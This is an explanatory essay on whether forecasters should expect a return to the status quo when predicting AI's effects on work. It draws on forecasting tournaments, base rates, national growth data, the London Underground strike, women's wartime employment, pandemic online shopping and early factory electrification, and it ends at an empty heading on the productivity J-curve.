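# Expecting a return to the status quo when forecasting how AI will change work

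## What does it mean to expect a return to the status quo?

A status quo prior is the starting assumption that things will stay near their present state or return to an earlier one. In statistics, a prior is the probability someone gives an outcome before weighing the evidence specific to the case. Professional and amateur forecasters often rely on a status quo prior. It matters for AI and work because many forecasts in that area are about whether jobs, hours and hiring will return to something like their old pattern or settle into a new one.

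The assumption appears in its plainest form in a prompt for forecasting bots run by Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events. The bots pass a question and some recent news to a language model and collect a probability. Wilson and Bash, who work at Metaculus, published the prompt after a tournament in early 2025. The model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one story that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". The prompt then includes a reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because change is usually slow.

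### Where the advice comes from

The advice is older than the bots. In 2011 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues entered a team of volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, in a tournament for forecasting world events, funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the volunteers beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Their training covered the "outside view", which means starting from how often similar things have happened before turning to the details of the case.

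*Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, a 2012 post by one volunteer on the forum LessWrong, lists useful forecasting habits, starting with "Favor the status quo". The volunteer took this tip from a blog post by Paul Hewitt, a fellow participant, who argued that a forecaster could generally beat most of the others by favouring the outcome in which nothing changes. The numerical evidence for the tip was weak, since Hewitt had been trading virtual money in a prediction market and the volunteer admitted that the results were hard to turn into probabilities.

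The volunteer's reasoning was better than the numbers. One question asked whether Marine Le Pen would drop out of the French presidential race before 10 April 2012. The volunteer started with a low probability because few people who launch a bid for the presidency give up before the contest begins. It can be tempting to start near 50% simply because someone has asked the question. The volunteer then looked for evidence of a change. Le Pen's party was reporting trouble collecting the endorsements it needed to get on the ballot, but it regularly reported this, and a shortage had kept its candidate out only once, in 1981. The volunteer gave the evidence modest weight and scored well.

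The party's past campaigns are a small example of a reference class, the set of similar past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability, or base rate. In the post's fuller example, from late September 2012, the project asked how the UN's food price index would move that month. The volunteer looked at the monthly changes since August 2011. Four of them had reached 3%, three down and one up, which gave a base rate of about two thirds for a smaller change. The first forecast was 15% for a large rise, 30% for a small rise, 30% for a small fall, 15% for a large fall and 10% for no change. The volunteer then moved ten points from the falls to the rises because of reports of a drought in the United States, but the forecast was still based mainly on the past year's changes. The index had a small rise.

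According to *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 2)*, the organisers sent feedback on what their best forecasters did, and by the project's second season the volunteer was attaching a short summary of the status quo and the base rates to most forecasts. The Metaculus prompt has a language model do much the same.

### Why most questions end in "no"

The rule works partly because the world changes slowly, and partly because of which questions people ask. Nobody runs a tournament question on whether France will still have a president next month. People write questions about whatever is in the news, which tends to cover upheaval. Tetlock described how this happens in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. If one expert confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and another thinks things will probably go on as they are,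 the strident one gets the airtime. This influences forecasters too. CXO Advisory, summarising Tetlock's 2005 book, lists among its findings that people generally put too much probability on change and too little on the status quo.

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, suggested a more mechanical cause. A question with a checkable answer needs an exact condition and a deadline, and each added detail makes a "yes" less likely. They were studying an internal prediction market at Google, where more than 2,000 employees had traded on events.

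Several other collections of questions have the same tilt. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025, mostly from news articles, and settled them in January 2026. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives figures for 200 questions that ForecastBench, a standard test for AI forecasters, takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Edelstein (2026), in *Better To Bet On 'No' In Order To Win Money At Kalshi*, reported on a study of markets on the betting exchange Kalshi about whether a named person or company will do a particular thing.

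| Questions | Share that ended in "yes" |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench, from markets and forecasting sites | 12% |
| Written by AI agents, autumn 2025 (Bosse and colleagues) | 29% |
| Metaculus, yes-or-no questions (Bosse and colleagues) | about 30% |
| Kalshi, named person or company (Edelstein) | about 32% |
| Google's internal market, two sets (Pratt and colleagues) | 35% and 40% |

A forecaster who knows nothing about a question except that someone asked it should start well below 50%. How far below depends on who asked. Even for Metaculus alone, the figure is about 30% over the site's history but 15% among the Metaculus questions in the ForecastBench sample.

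On Kalshi, traders bought "yes" about 61% of the time in those same markets. The large gap between the two percentages doesn't necessarily mean traders were wrong, because a bet that usually loses can still be a good bet at a low enough price.

The tilt towards "no" also mostly disappears when the question is about a number. Half of ForecastBench's questions ask whether a statistic, such as an interest rate or a temperature, will be higher on a later date than today. The answer was "yes" a little over 40% of the time. For a number that moves every day, "no" means that it fell or stayed the same, which isn't especially the status quo.

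Pratt and colleagues ran into a related problem. They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. With a simple prompt, Google's PaLM 2 model scored 0.122, against 0.133 for the employees' market. When the researchers gave "yes" and "no" events equal weight, the employees scored better, 0.175 to 0.196. The researchers also reworded every event as its opposite. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the model's averaged 0.25 and 0.60, so it leaned towards "no" whichever way the event was worded. When most events in a set don't happen, this bias improves the score just as good judgement about the status quo would.

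Telling a language model to favour the status quo doesn't improve its forecasts much. All eleven of Metaculus's own bots in the early-2025 tournament had the same sentence in their prompt telling them to do so. One, built on OpenAI's o1 model, came first of 45, while another, built on the older GPT-4o, came 44th. When Wilson later tried two rival prompts on five models, they beat the Metaculus prompt on three and lost to it on two. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a plain prompt. Telling a model to start from the historical frequency of similar events improved its Brier score by 0.011, on scores of around 0.21. That was among the best results, but it was not statistically significant.

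Actually working out the base rate looks more useful than hearing that base rates are important. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's survey of its own tournaments, found that 40% of the top fifteen prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 calculated base rates explicitly, against 7% of the lower half of winners. (This is a correlation among a few dozen bots, so it could easily reflect more careful builders.)

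### Level, trend and growth rate

"Things will go back to normal" can mean at least three things, and they can disagree badly. Reversion is movement back towards an earlier level, an earlier trend or an earlier growth rate after a disturbance. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people and grows by 2% a year, so that it reaches 104,000 in year 2. In year 3 a shock cuts it to 90,000. Here are three forecasts, in thousands of workers, that all expect a return to normal:

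| What returns | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old level | 104.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 104.0 | 104.0 | 104.0 |
| The old trend | 104.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 110.4 | 112.6 | 114.9 |
| The old growth rate | 104.0 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 97.4 |

In the top row, the occupation returns to its size before the shock and stays there. In the middle row, it catches up with the trend it would have followed without the shock. In the bottom row, it goes back to growing by 2% a year but never catches up with that trend, and in year 7 it is still 15% below it.

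The bottom row shows a reversion and a structural break at the same time. A structural break is a lasting change in the level or trend of a quantity, after which its past is a poor guide to its future. In this case, the growth rate returned to normal but the level didn't. In year 7, one person could say that the shock to the occupation had passed and another that it had done permanent damage, and both would be right.

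The same ambiguity exists without any shock, because "nothing changes" might mean that a number stays put or that it keeps moving as before. The Good Judgment Project asked whether the UN refugee agency's count of registered Syrian refugees would pass 250,000 before 1 April 2013. "No" looks like the status quo answer, since the count was still below 250,000. Several of the volunteer's teammates gave "yes" a probability of only 75%. But the count was rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day. On 1 September 2012, with 212 days to go, even the slower pace would have added 212,000 people to those already registered. The answer could only be "no" if the flow of refugees more or less stopped, and soon. The count passed 250,000 with six months to spare. The volunteer told this story to teach the habit of spelling out what the opposite outcome would require. It also shows how a forecaster can go wrong by applying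 a status quo prior to the level of something that has a strong trend.

Tetlock's earlier research is easy to misread in the same way. He collected some 28,000 predictions from experts, and the average expert did slightly worse than simple algorithms that predicted "more of the same", as Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* puts it. These algorithms extrapolated trends, so if a line was rising, they predicted that it would keep rising. In some cases, "more of the same" therefore meant continued change, though people sometimes take the result as proof that nothing much ever happens.

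The rule sometimes fails. Another question was whether government forces would take the Somali town of Kismayo before 1 November 2012. Favouring the status quo meant answering "no", but they took the town. The volunteer offered this as a counter-example and added that finding a reference class would also have been hard. It could have been Somali towns, or towns facing an offensive anywhere. One miss doesn't discredit a rule that is only meant to be right more often than not, but a forecaster would have needed to know about the military campaign to predict this outcome.

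### The evidence from national growth rates

The strongest economic evidence for reversion comes from countries' growth rates. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) argued against forecasts that China and India would keep growing at close to their recent speed for decades. "Regression to the mean" is the tendency of unusually high or low figures to be followed by ones nearer the average. Pritchett and Summers compared each country's growth in income per head in one decade with its growth in the next, for up to 142 countries since 1950. The correlation between consecutive decades was between 0.24 and 0.36, so growth in one decade explained only 6% to 13% of the variation in the next. With two decades in between, the correlation was 0.15 in one comparison and roughly zero in the other.

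In a forecast, this works as follows:

expected growth = average growth + *b* × (recent growth − average growth)

If *b* is 1, the forecast is that the country keeps growing at its recent rate. If *b* is 0, the best guess is the average, whatever the country's recent growth. Pritchett and Summers put *b* at about 0.3 for a forecast one decade ahead. For a country growing at 9% a year when the average is 2%, the forecast is 2 + 0.3 × 7, or 4.1%. Their forecast for China, which also allowed for its income level, was 3.9% a year over two decades, after growth of 9.7% a year in the 2000s. On that forecast, China's economy would reach about $20 trillion in 2033, compared with $60 trillion if it kept growing at its earlier pace.

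Professional forecasters seemed to underrate this. When Pritchett and Summers ran the same regression on the International Monetary Fund's forecasts, *b* was 0.48, compared with 0.26 for actual growth over a similar period.

They also examined all 28 recorded spells of growth above 6% a year. The median spell lasted nine years, just one year longer than the minimum their method allowed. Of the 21 that had ended, 19 ended in a slowdown, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%, close to the world average. Slumps faded even faster than booms. From 1980 to 2011, *b* was 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and only 0.07 for those growing more slowly.

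It's an impressive set of numbers, and I think the right lesson for forecasts of work is narrower than it first appears.

In the pattern Pritchett and Summers describe, the growth rate reverts to normal. Taiwan grew at 6.8% a year for 32 years, which multiplies income more than eightfold, and then slowed to 3.5%, but it remained far richer than it was in 1962. If AI sped up productivity growth for a decade and the rate then fell back to normal, that would fit the same pattern, and working life could still be unrecognisable.

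The return to average growth is also often abrupt. Brazil's income per head grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980, then hardly grew for 22 years. Pritchett and Summers found that slowdowns are more likely to be sudden and large than gradual and small. When growth returns to average this suddenly, it causes a structural break in the trend of income, so someone in 1980 who expected Brazil's trend to continue would have been badly wrong. A status quo prior about the trend does best when the trend is already close to the average. Denmark's income per head grew by 1.9% a year from 1890 to 1916, and extrapolating that rate for 94 years gives a figure within 2% of the actual level in 2010. Pritchett and Summers attribute this to 1.9% being near the average to begin with.

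These comparisons between countries show fast growers falling back towards the average, but they can't show what happens if something shifts the average itself. A technology that raised growth everywhere at once would raise the average that countries regress to, and the correlations between decades could look exactly the same as before. The data also don't cover jobs, hours or hiring, which may not behave like income.

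### Short questions and long forecasts

The status quo rule's reputation comes from short-term, narrow questions. The Metaculus tournament's questions all resolved within the quarter, and the AI-written ones of autumn 2025 resolved by the end of December. Tetlock said in a class published by Edge (2015) that the Good Judgment Project's best volunteers, the "superforecasters", could forecast about as accurately 400 days ahead as ordinary participants could 80 days ahead. That project's tournament had few questions that looked much further ahead. On older questions that ran for five years, he said, it was very hard for anyone to do much better than chance, and those who did still couldn't beat simple extrapolation.

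The status quo is less likely to last over a longer horizon, even if the chance of change in any given month stays the same. Suppose an arrangement has a 1% chance of ending each month. The chance that it ends within three months is about 3%, so a forecaster who bets on the status quo will usually be right. Within ten years, the chance is about 70%. A forecaster who learned to expect the status quo on quarterly questions and does the same on a ten-year question, without adjusting for the horizon, will be far too confident that nothing will change.

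Some forecasts have been tested over longer periods. Tetlock's research on experts, which led to the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, also produced forecasts in 1988 and 1997, some of which could not be scored until 2022. *Long range subjective probability* examines these forecasts, which are about national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly and rarely. It isn't obvious that office work in the age of AI will change as slowly or as rarely.

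In the opinion piece *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker accepts that expecting things to stay much the same is usually a sensible place to start, but argues that this default can fail for events with no close precedent. In early 2020, for example, many experts and newspapers treated Covid as a lesser threat than flu and waited for proof before changing their minds. The example is fair, but Zucker chose it with hindsight, and a list of the outbreaks that fizzled out would make the default look better.

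For AI, then, a lot depends on the reference class. One candidate is general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Someone who puts AI in this class will expect lasting change, but not necessarily soon, because the benefits come only after complementary investment in new buildings, processes, skills and organisation. Someone who instead groups AI with everything that newspapers were once excited about will get a very different base rate.

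What it means to expect a return to the status quo also depends on what is being forecast. A status quo prior could be badly wrong about what AI systems can do while holding up fairly well for diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. Researchers also score occupations for AI exposure, which measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is already used for. A high score shows where change is possible, but not whether employers will cut jobs, add them or assign different work.

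A return to the status quo means different things for different labour market statistics. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is a level, so "no change" means that the number stays where it is. Occupational churn, the share of employment that shifts between occupations over a period, already measures change. If churn stays at its usual rate, the mix of jobs keeps shifting, and after twenty years it may look very different.

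## Why do some habits return after a shock while others do not?

People who change their behaviour in a crisis often change back when it ends, but the share who do varies a lot. Three cases have good enough records to compare the initial change with how much of it lasted: a two-day strike on the London Underground, the entry of American women into paid work during the Second World War, and the rush to online shopping in 2020.

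### The London Underground strike

London Underground workers began a 48-hour strike on the evening of 4 February 2014. A lack of staff closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the strike, and services were back to normal by Friday 7 February. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used records from Oyster cards, London's rechargeable travel cards, to find out which passengers went back to their old routes.

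Each card has its own number, so the researchers could follow the same traveller from 19 January to 15 February. Their sample was 18,113 commuters who had used the Underground in the morning rush hour on every ordinary working day and on at least one strike day. They defined a commuter's usual journey as the pair of stations the commuter had used most often before the strike. Nearly four in five switched from that journey during the strike.

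People change their routines anyway, so counting changed routes would exaggerate the strike's effect. The researchers therefore compared commuters who had left their usual journey during the strike with those who hadn't. They looked most closely at 6,946 people who had made exactly the same trip every morning before the strike. On Friday 14 February, those whom the strike had disrupted were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the others to make a different trip. About one in 20 had kept a new route, and the rest had gone back.

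That figure is at the top of the study's range. The difference was 2.6 points when the researchers instead counted people as disrupted if their usual first or last station had closed. They prefer the higher number because the station count misses people who usually changed trains at a closed station. But people who left their usual journey during the strike may also change routes more readily, which would push the higher number up. Also, 14 February was only a week after the strike, so some of the switchers may have returned to their old routes later.

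Commuters who switched routes seem to have learned something from the disruption. London's Underground map shows the order of stations but distorts distances. For example, a train runs between Covent Garden and Leicester Square, which are only 260 metres apart. Disrupted commuters tended to switch more often where the map was more misleading, though the effect was statistically significant in only seven of the twelve versions of the test. People who had been using slow lines also seemed to switch more often.

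Disrupted commuters ended up saving an average of about 20 seconds on a trip that averaged 32 minutes. That average includes everyone who went back to their old commute. If the whole saving went to the one in 20 who switched, each of them gained nearly seven minutes each way, which they could have been saving before the disruption.

### American women after the Second World War

Between early 1941 and mid-1944, the number of American women in the labour force rose by more than 7 million, from about 14 million. By the spring of 1946, women's participation rate was almost back to its pre-war level. Economists still disagree about whether the war had a lasting effect, because women's paid work kept rising for decades afterwards.

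In *The Role of World War II in the Rise of Women's Work* (1991), the economist Claudia Goldin used women's work histories from surveys in 1944 and 1951. She found that almost half of the women who started work during the war had stopped before 1950. More than half of the married women working in 1950 had already had a job in 1940, and more than half of the 1940s' new entrants had started after the war. Wartime entrants made up only 20% of the married women aged 27 to 51 who were employed in 1951.

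*Shocking Labor Supply* (Goldin and Olivetti, 2013) re-examined World War II's effect on women's work with a different design, comparing states by the share of men aged 18 to 44 who were taken into the armed forces. That share ranged from 40% to 54%, partly because farmers, fathers and some war-industry workers could defer service. Where more men left, employers had more jobs to fill and more wives had absent husbands. Acemoglu, Autor and Lyle had used the same differences in 2004 to study wages, and their results suggested that the war had made women more willing to work at a given wage.

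Goldin and Olivetti compared white married women who had been young during the war with similar women in 1940. Among those who had finished high school, mobilisation had a large effect. The share of men mobilised differed by roughly 6.8 percentage points between a typical high-mobilisation state and a typical low one. With that gap, women aged 25 to 34 in 1950 who had been married without children during the war worked 2.9 weeks a year more in the high state, an increase of about 28%. In 1960, women aged 35 to 44 who had been married during the war were still working two to three weeks more. Mobilisation had no reliable effect on women who hadn't finished high school.

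The likely reason is the kind of job, since office jobs were easier to keep or find again. In 1944, almost 80% of the wartime entrants who had finished high school were in white-collar work, while about 75% of those who hadn't were in blue-collar jobs, mostly in manufacturing, where women were often unwelcome.

In *The Rise and Fall of Female Labor Force Participation* (2018), Rose used new data on wartime job placements and found that where women went to work during the war depended mainly on where the war industries were, and much less on how many men had been drafted. After the war, returning veterans and cuts in those industries pushed many women out of their jobs, although they wanted to keep working. By 1950, the areas with the most wartime work showed only limited effects on women's participation and had barely more women in durable goods factories.

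Some of this disagreement comes from counting different groups of women. A real effect on married women with a high school diploma can almost vanish in an average over all women, especially if employment among those without a diploma returned to its prewar level. Goldin's 1991 figures describe who was working in 1950, but they can't show how many of those women would have been working without the war.

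The studies also measure the shock differently, which is harder to reconcile. If Rose is right that the draft did little to decide where women took war jobs, differences between high-draft and low-draft states may reflect something other than wartime work. Goldin and Olivetti found no consistent relationship between women's work in 1940 and later draft rates. This makes it less likely that the states were different to begin with, but it can't rule out differences that arose during or after the war for other reasons.

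A comparison between states also can't measure the war's total effect on national participation. Goldin and Olivetti estimate that, among women without children, participation in 1950 rose by 0.96 points for each extra point of mobilisation. The average state mobilised about 46% of its men, so applying the estimate to the whole war would give a rise of 44 points, but the group's actual participation rate was about 22%. The estimate only describes differences between fairly similar states.

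The studies suggest that most of the wartime jump in women's employment was gone within a few years, but that part of it lasted among women whose new jobs outlived the war. Whether the jobs lasted mattered more than any change in the women's preferences, since many who left would have liked to stay.

According to *The Missing Men. World War I and Female Labor Force Participation*, French women's participation rose more where more soldiers had died, and it stayed higher throughout the interwar years. Most American soldiers came home in 1945 and took up civilian work, but the deaths in France left widows without an income and single women with poorer prospects of marrying, so women still had these reasons to work after the war ended.

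### Online shopping after the pandemic

When shops closed in the spring of 2020, online shopping's share of American retail sales rose from 11.9% to 16.3% in a single quarter. FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026) lists the US Census Bureau's quarterly figures back to 1999. To estimate what the share would have been without the closures, the third column below extends a straight line fitted to the twenty quarters from 2015 to 2019, when the share grew by about 0.86 percentage points a year.

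| Quarter | Actual share (%) | 2015–19 trend (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2020 | 16.3 | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| Q2 2021 | 14.6 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Q2 2022 | 14.2 | 13.0 | 1.2 |
| Q2 2023 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 1.4 |
| Q2 2024 | 16.1 | 14.8 | 1.3 |
| Q2 2025 | 16.3 | 15.6 | 0.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 0.6 |

By early 2026, the share had returned most of the way to its old trend, with about an eighth of the original jump left, though it never fell back to its old level.

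Even the remaining eighth of the jump is doubtful. A straight line from the first quarter of 2015 to the last quarter of 2019 is slightly steeper than the fitted one, and when extended it reaches 16.9% in early 2026, which leaves none of the jump. If the share had instead kept growing by the same percentage each quarter as it did between those two dates, it would have reached about 21%, and the pandemic would seem to have left online shopping behind its old path. I wouldn't put much weight on that curve, because a share can't keep compounding for long, but the yearly gains had been getting bigger before 2020.

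The data are uncertain by about as much as the gap that remains in the table. In August 2026, the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) gave the online share for the second quarter as 16.4% before seasonal adjustment. In November, after a revision, FRED listed 17.1% for the same quarter, a difference of 0.7 points.

Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops, bet instead that the online share of shopping would "permanently leap ahead by 5 or even 10 years", and expanded the company to match. In July 2022 Shopify cut about a tenth of its staff, nearly 1,000 people (Fortune, 2022). Lütke described the bet and took the blame in a memo that Morton (2022) reprinted in *Shopify Announces Layoffs, 10% Reduction In Workforce*.

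On the trend line above, the 2020 peak was nearly six years ahead of schedule, so even the lower end of the bet assumed that almost the whole jump would last. By the quarter before the memo, the lead had shrunk to a little over a year. Lütke wrote that the mix of online and physical sales was back to roughly the level expected from pre-Covid figures, which is about right.

The bet may still have been reasonable when Lütke made it. He argued in the memo that if there was a chance of a permanent leap, Shopify had to be large enough to serve it. A company can reasonably prepare for something it thinks is unlikely if being unprepared would do enough damage, so the hiring of 2020 and 2021 does not show that Shopify thought the leap was probable.

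### A rule for when people try something and when they keep it

Economists have a standard rule for searching among options of unknown value. In simple terms, a person or firm tries something new only if

chance that it is better × gain if it is better > cost of trying it

We can use the strike to roughly estimate the left-hand side. A disrupted commuter had about a one in 20 chance of finding a route that saved about 13 minutes a day, an average saving of 40 seconds a day. Larcom and colleagues valued this at about £380, assuming that a better route would last four years and using a survey-based estimate that cutting 44 minutes from a daily commute is worth about 35% of a month's pay. If commuters had been following the rule, trying the best untried route for one morning must have cost them more than £380, which seems absurd.

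The researchers concluded that people experiment too little. Their calculation is fragile because it relies on an average that could only be seen afterwards and on a rough way of pricing minutes. It has some room for error, though, since the figure would be about £100 even if commuters discounted the future by 80% a year. In the later journal version, which is a little more cautious, Larcom and colleagues claim only that search costs alone can't explain why people stayed on worse routes.

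A shock overrides the rule by forcing people to try a new way. Afterwards the burden of trying it no longer counts, and they only have to compare it with the old way. They keep the new way if it proved better, as it did for one commuter in 20, but they can also keep it for two other reasons.

One reason a new habit can last for years after a shock, without becoming permanent, is that someone has sunk money into it. Suppose a clinic could buy equipment for video appointments for $20,000 and expects it to bring in an extra $3,000 a year for five years. That's only $15,000, so the clinic doesn't buy it. Then an epidemic closes the waiting room and the clinic has to. When the epidemic ends, the $20,000 is gone either way, and the choice is between $3,000 a year and nothing, so the clinic keeps using the equipment. Five years later the equipment wears out, and the clinic has to decide again whether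 to buy. Unless the price has fallen or the appointments have turned out better than expected, it will drop them.

There is little evidence from women's wartime work that habits last because people invested in skills during a shock. Any skills women built up during the war should have raised their pay afterwards. But in Goldin's surveys, having worked during the war didn't raise women's earnings in 1950 in the way most theories about the war would predict.

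The other reason a new habit can last is that other people have adopted it too. A video meeting is useful only if both sides are willing to have one, so each firm may wait for the rest. A shock that makes everyone switch at once solves this problem, and when it ends, no single firm gains much by switching back alone. The same is partly true of working from home.

Competition can bring a habit back. Business travel collapsed in 2020, and firms could probably do without much of it while their rivals weren't flying either. Once one salesperson starts visiting clients again, a rival who stays at home may lose the contract. I expect sales trips to come back more fully than trips to see colleagues in another office, because a firm can decide on its own to stop the internal trips.

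Telehealth, which means seeing a doctor by phone or video, has lasted in large part because the US government kept paying for it. Before 2020, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, paid for video appointments mainly when a rural patient travelled to a clinic to take the call. The government waived those limits in March 2020, and Congress extended the waivers several times after the emergency ended. It's hard to say how many patients and doctors would have kept using telehealth under the old rules.

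The rule also assumes that people who try something new can choose whether to keep it, as commuters can. Many women in wartime factories couldn't, because employers were cutting war production and veterans were returning to civilian jobs. Even if their experience had been entirely good, the habit would still have ended. This is normal for changes at work, since a worker who likes a new arrangement usually needs an employer who likes it too.

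### From a shock to a technology

These cases don't show that most workers will go back to their old ways once the excitement about AI has passed. The 19 in 20 commuters who went back to their old route did so because the strike had ended and the route was as good as before. AI will still be available, and if it keeps improving, the old way of working will get worse by comparison every year.

Suppose a firm tries a new tool only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of a trial. If the gain is 60 and the cost is 100, it doesn't try the tool. A temporary shock doesn't change these numbers, so a firm that the shock didn't affect still won't try the tool afterwards. Now suppose the expected gain grows by 30% a year and the cost falls by 20% a year. After one year, the gain is 78 and the cost is 80, so the firm still doesn't try the tool. After two years, the gain is 101 and the cost is 64. The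 firm now has a reason to try the tool without being forced to, and that reason doesn't later go away.

Expected improvement can also delay adoption. A firm may sensibly wait if it expects the trial to be cheaper and the tool to be better next year, even when trying it now would be worthwhile. So a technology that improves quickly won't necessarily spread quickly, and a year of little change isn't much evidence against larger changes later.

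Online shopping is the most useful of the three cases for AI because it contains both persistent and temporary causes. The internet, better websites and faster delivery added most of a percentage point to the online share every year before 2020 and kept adding to it afterwards. The closure of shops during lockdown was a temporary shock on top of that trend, and its effect mostly faded. AI, as a technology, resembles the persistent causes, so it would be a mistake to expect its effects to fade as the lockdown's did.

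Some changes around AI will still be temporary disruptions, like a lockdown. An employer might order everyone to use a chatbot for three months, or stop hiring because the board expects software to do the work soon. Employers can reverse those decisions, and the strike suggests that many people will drop a tool they had to try unless it clearly helps them. Whether a change lasts depends on whether the old arrangement is still available, and still as good, once the disruption ends. Jobs can come back after a hiring freeze based on a wrong forecast, but they probably won't if software now does the work more cheaply, for the same reason that women's work in France didn't fall back after 1918.

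The shock cases are more useful for showing what holds a working practice in place. A hospital whose insurers pay only for a human's work will change more slowly than one whose insurers pay either way. A firm whose clients expect a person at the meeting will keep sending one until enough rivals stop. Rules and expectations like these can delay AI's effects for years, and the effects can then arrive suddenly when an insurer or a regulator changes its policy. Money already spent on the old way of working also keeps it in place until the equipment wears out or the contract ends.

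None of the three cases is evidence of how fast a technology improves or how many tasks it will eventually do. The 5% of commuters who switched reflects how many Londoners had a better route they didn't know about. Neither that figure nor the eighth of the online shopping jump that lasted is a base rate for the share of workers who will keep using AI.

The strike does show that people can miss an easy improvement for a long time. Commuters made the same trip every morning and could have tested another route at the risk of one slow journey, yet they missed savings of several minutes. Most workplaces give much less clear feedback, so AI could be able to do a task well long before most people use it for that task. But a commuter on a slow route loses only time, while a firm can lose customers to a competitor that tried the new method. Its managers therefore have a reason to experiment that the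 commuters lacked. Where competition is weak, as in much of government, old habits should last longer.

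## Why did electric power take decades to change factory work?

Unlike the Underground strike and the lockdowns, electric power was permanent, and it kept getting cheaper and easier to use for decades. Even so, about 36 years passed between the first electric motor in an American factory, probably in 1883, and the productivity surge that economists now associate with electricity. The economist Paul David made the delay well known with a short 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. According to the newsletter piece *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David was trying to explain why computers had so far done little to raise measured productivity.

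### Shafts, belts and motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the change largely from engineering journals of the time. In a typical steam-powered factory, one central engine turned line shafts, long metal rods that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts running through holes in the ceilings carried power between storeys. Other belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and those to the machines. To start a machine, the operator pulled a lever that moved its belt onto a driving pulley.

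This system required machines to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work then had to travel back and forth across the building. The shafts turned all day however few machines were running, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a line shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

The first large electric motors replaced only the steam engine. In the 1890s a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in its basement next to the old engines. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts, so very little changed for the weavers upstairs.

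The next step was group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way. One department could now work late without turning the shafts in the others, and coal use typically fell by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%. A manager who saw electricity as a cheaper way to turn a shaft had little reason to switch quickly.

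The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. But managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and run cranes overhead. They could also add a department without rehanging shafts or stopping production. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

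In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20% or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. So engineers knew about the main benefit nearly two decades before it appeared in national statistics.

### The slow conversion

The figures below come from Devine's 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The first column gives electric motors' share of the total power capacity for driving factory machinery.

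| Year | Electric share (%) | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Total hours worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3 | 126.8 | 141.5 |
| 1899 | 4.8 | 146.2 | 184.4 |
| 1909 | 24.7 | 166.5 | 255.5 |
| 1919 | 53.1 | 186.6 | 320.4 |
| 1929 | 78.4 | 321.5 | 304.9 |

Output per hour grew by 1.4% a year in the 1890s, 1.3% in the 1900s and 1.1% in the 1910s, even though more than half of factory power capacity was electric by 1919. From 1919 to 1929, it grew by 5.6% a year.

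Electricity's share of factory power is a poor measure of how far factory work had changed. A motor turning an old line shaft counts the same as one built into a lathe, and group drive remained common through the First World War. The share also overstates how much of the work electricity was doing, because unit drive needs much more motor capacity than group drive.

Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, spread slowly partly because manufacturers had always built machine tools for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers adapted only 30% of their product lines to individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909, 64% of factory motor capacity ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. By 1919, 57% ran on electricity from utilities.

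Many owners also had steam plants that still worked. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the fact that replacing a serviceable factory wasn't profitable. Firms added motors to their old equipment instead, and many could take full advantage of unit drive only when the investment boom of the 1920s led them to build new plants. Some kept the old system much longer; one shoe factory in Maine ran its machines from an electrically driven line shaft until 1962.

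### The productivity J-curve

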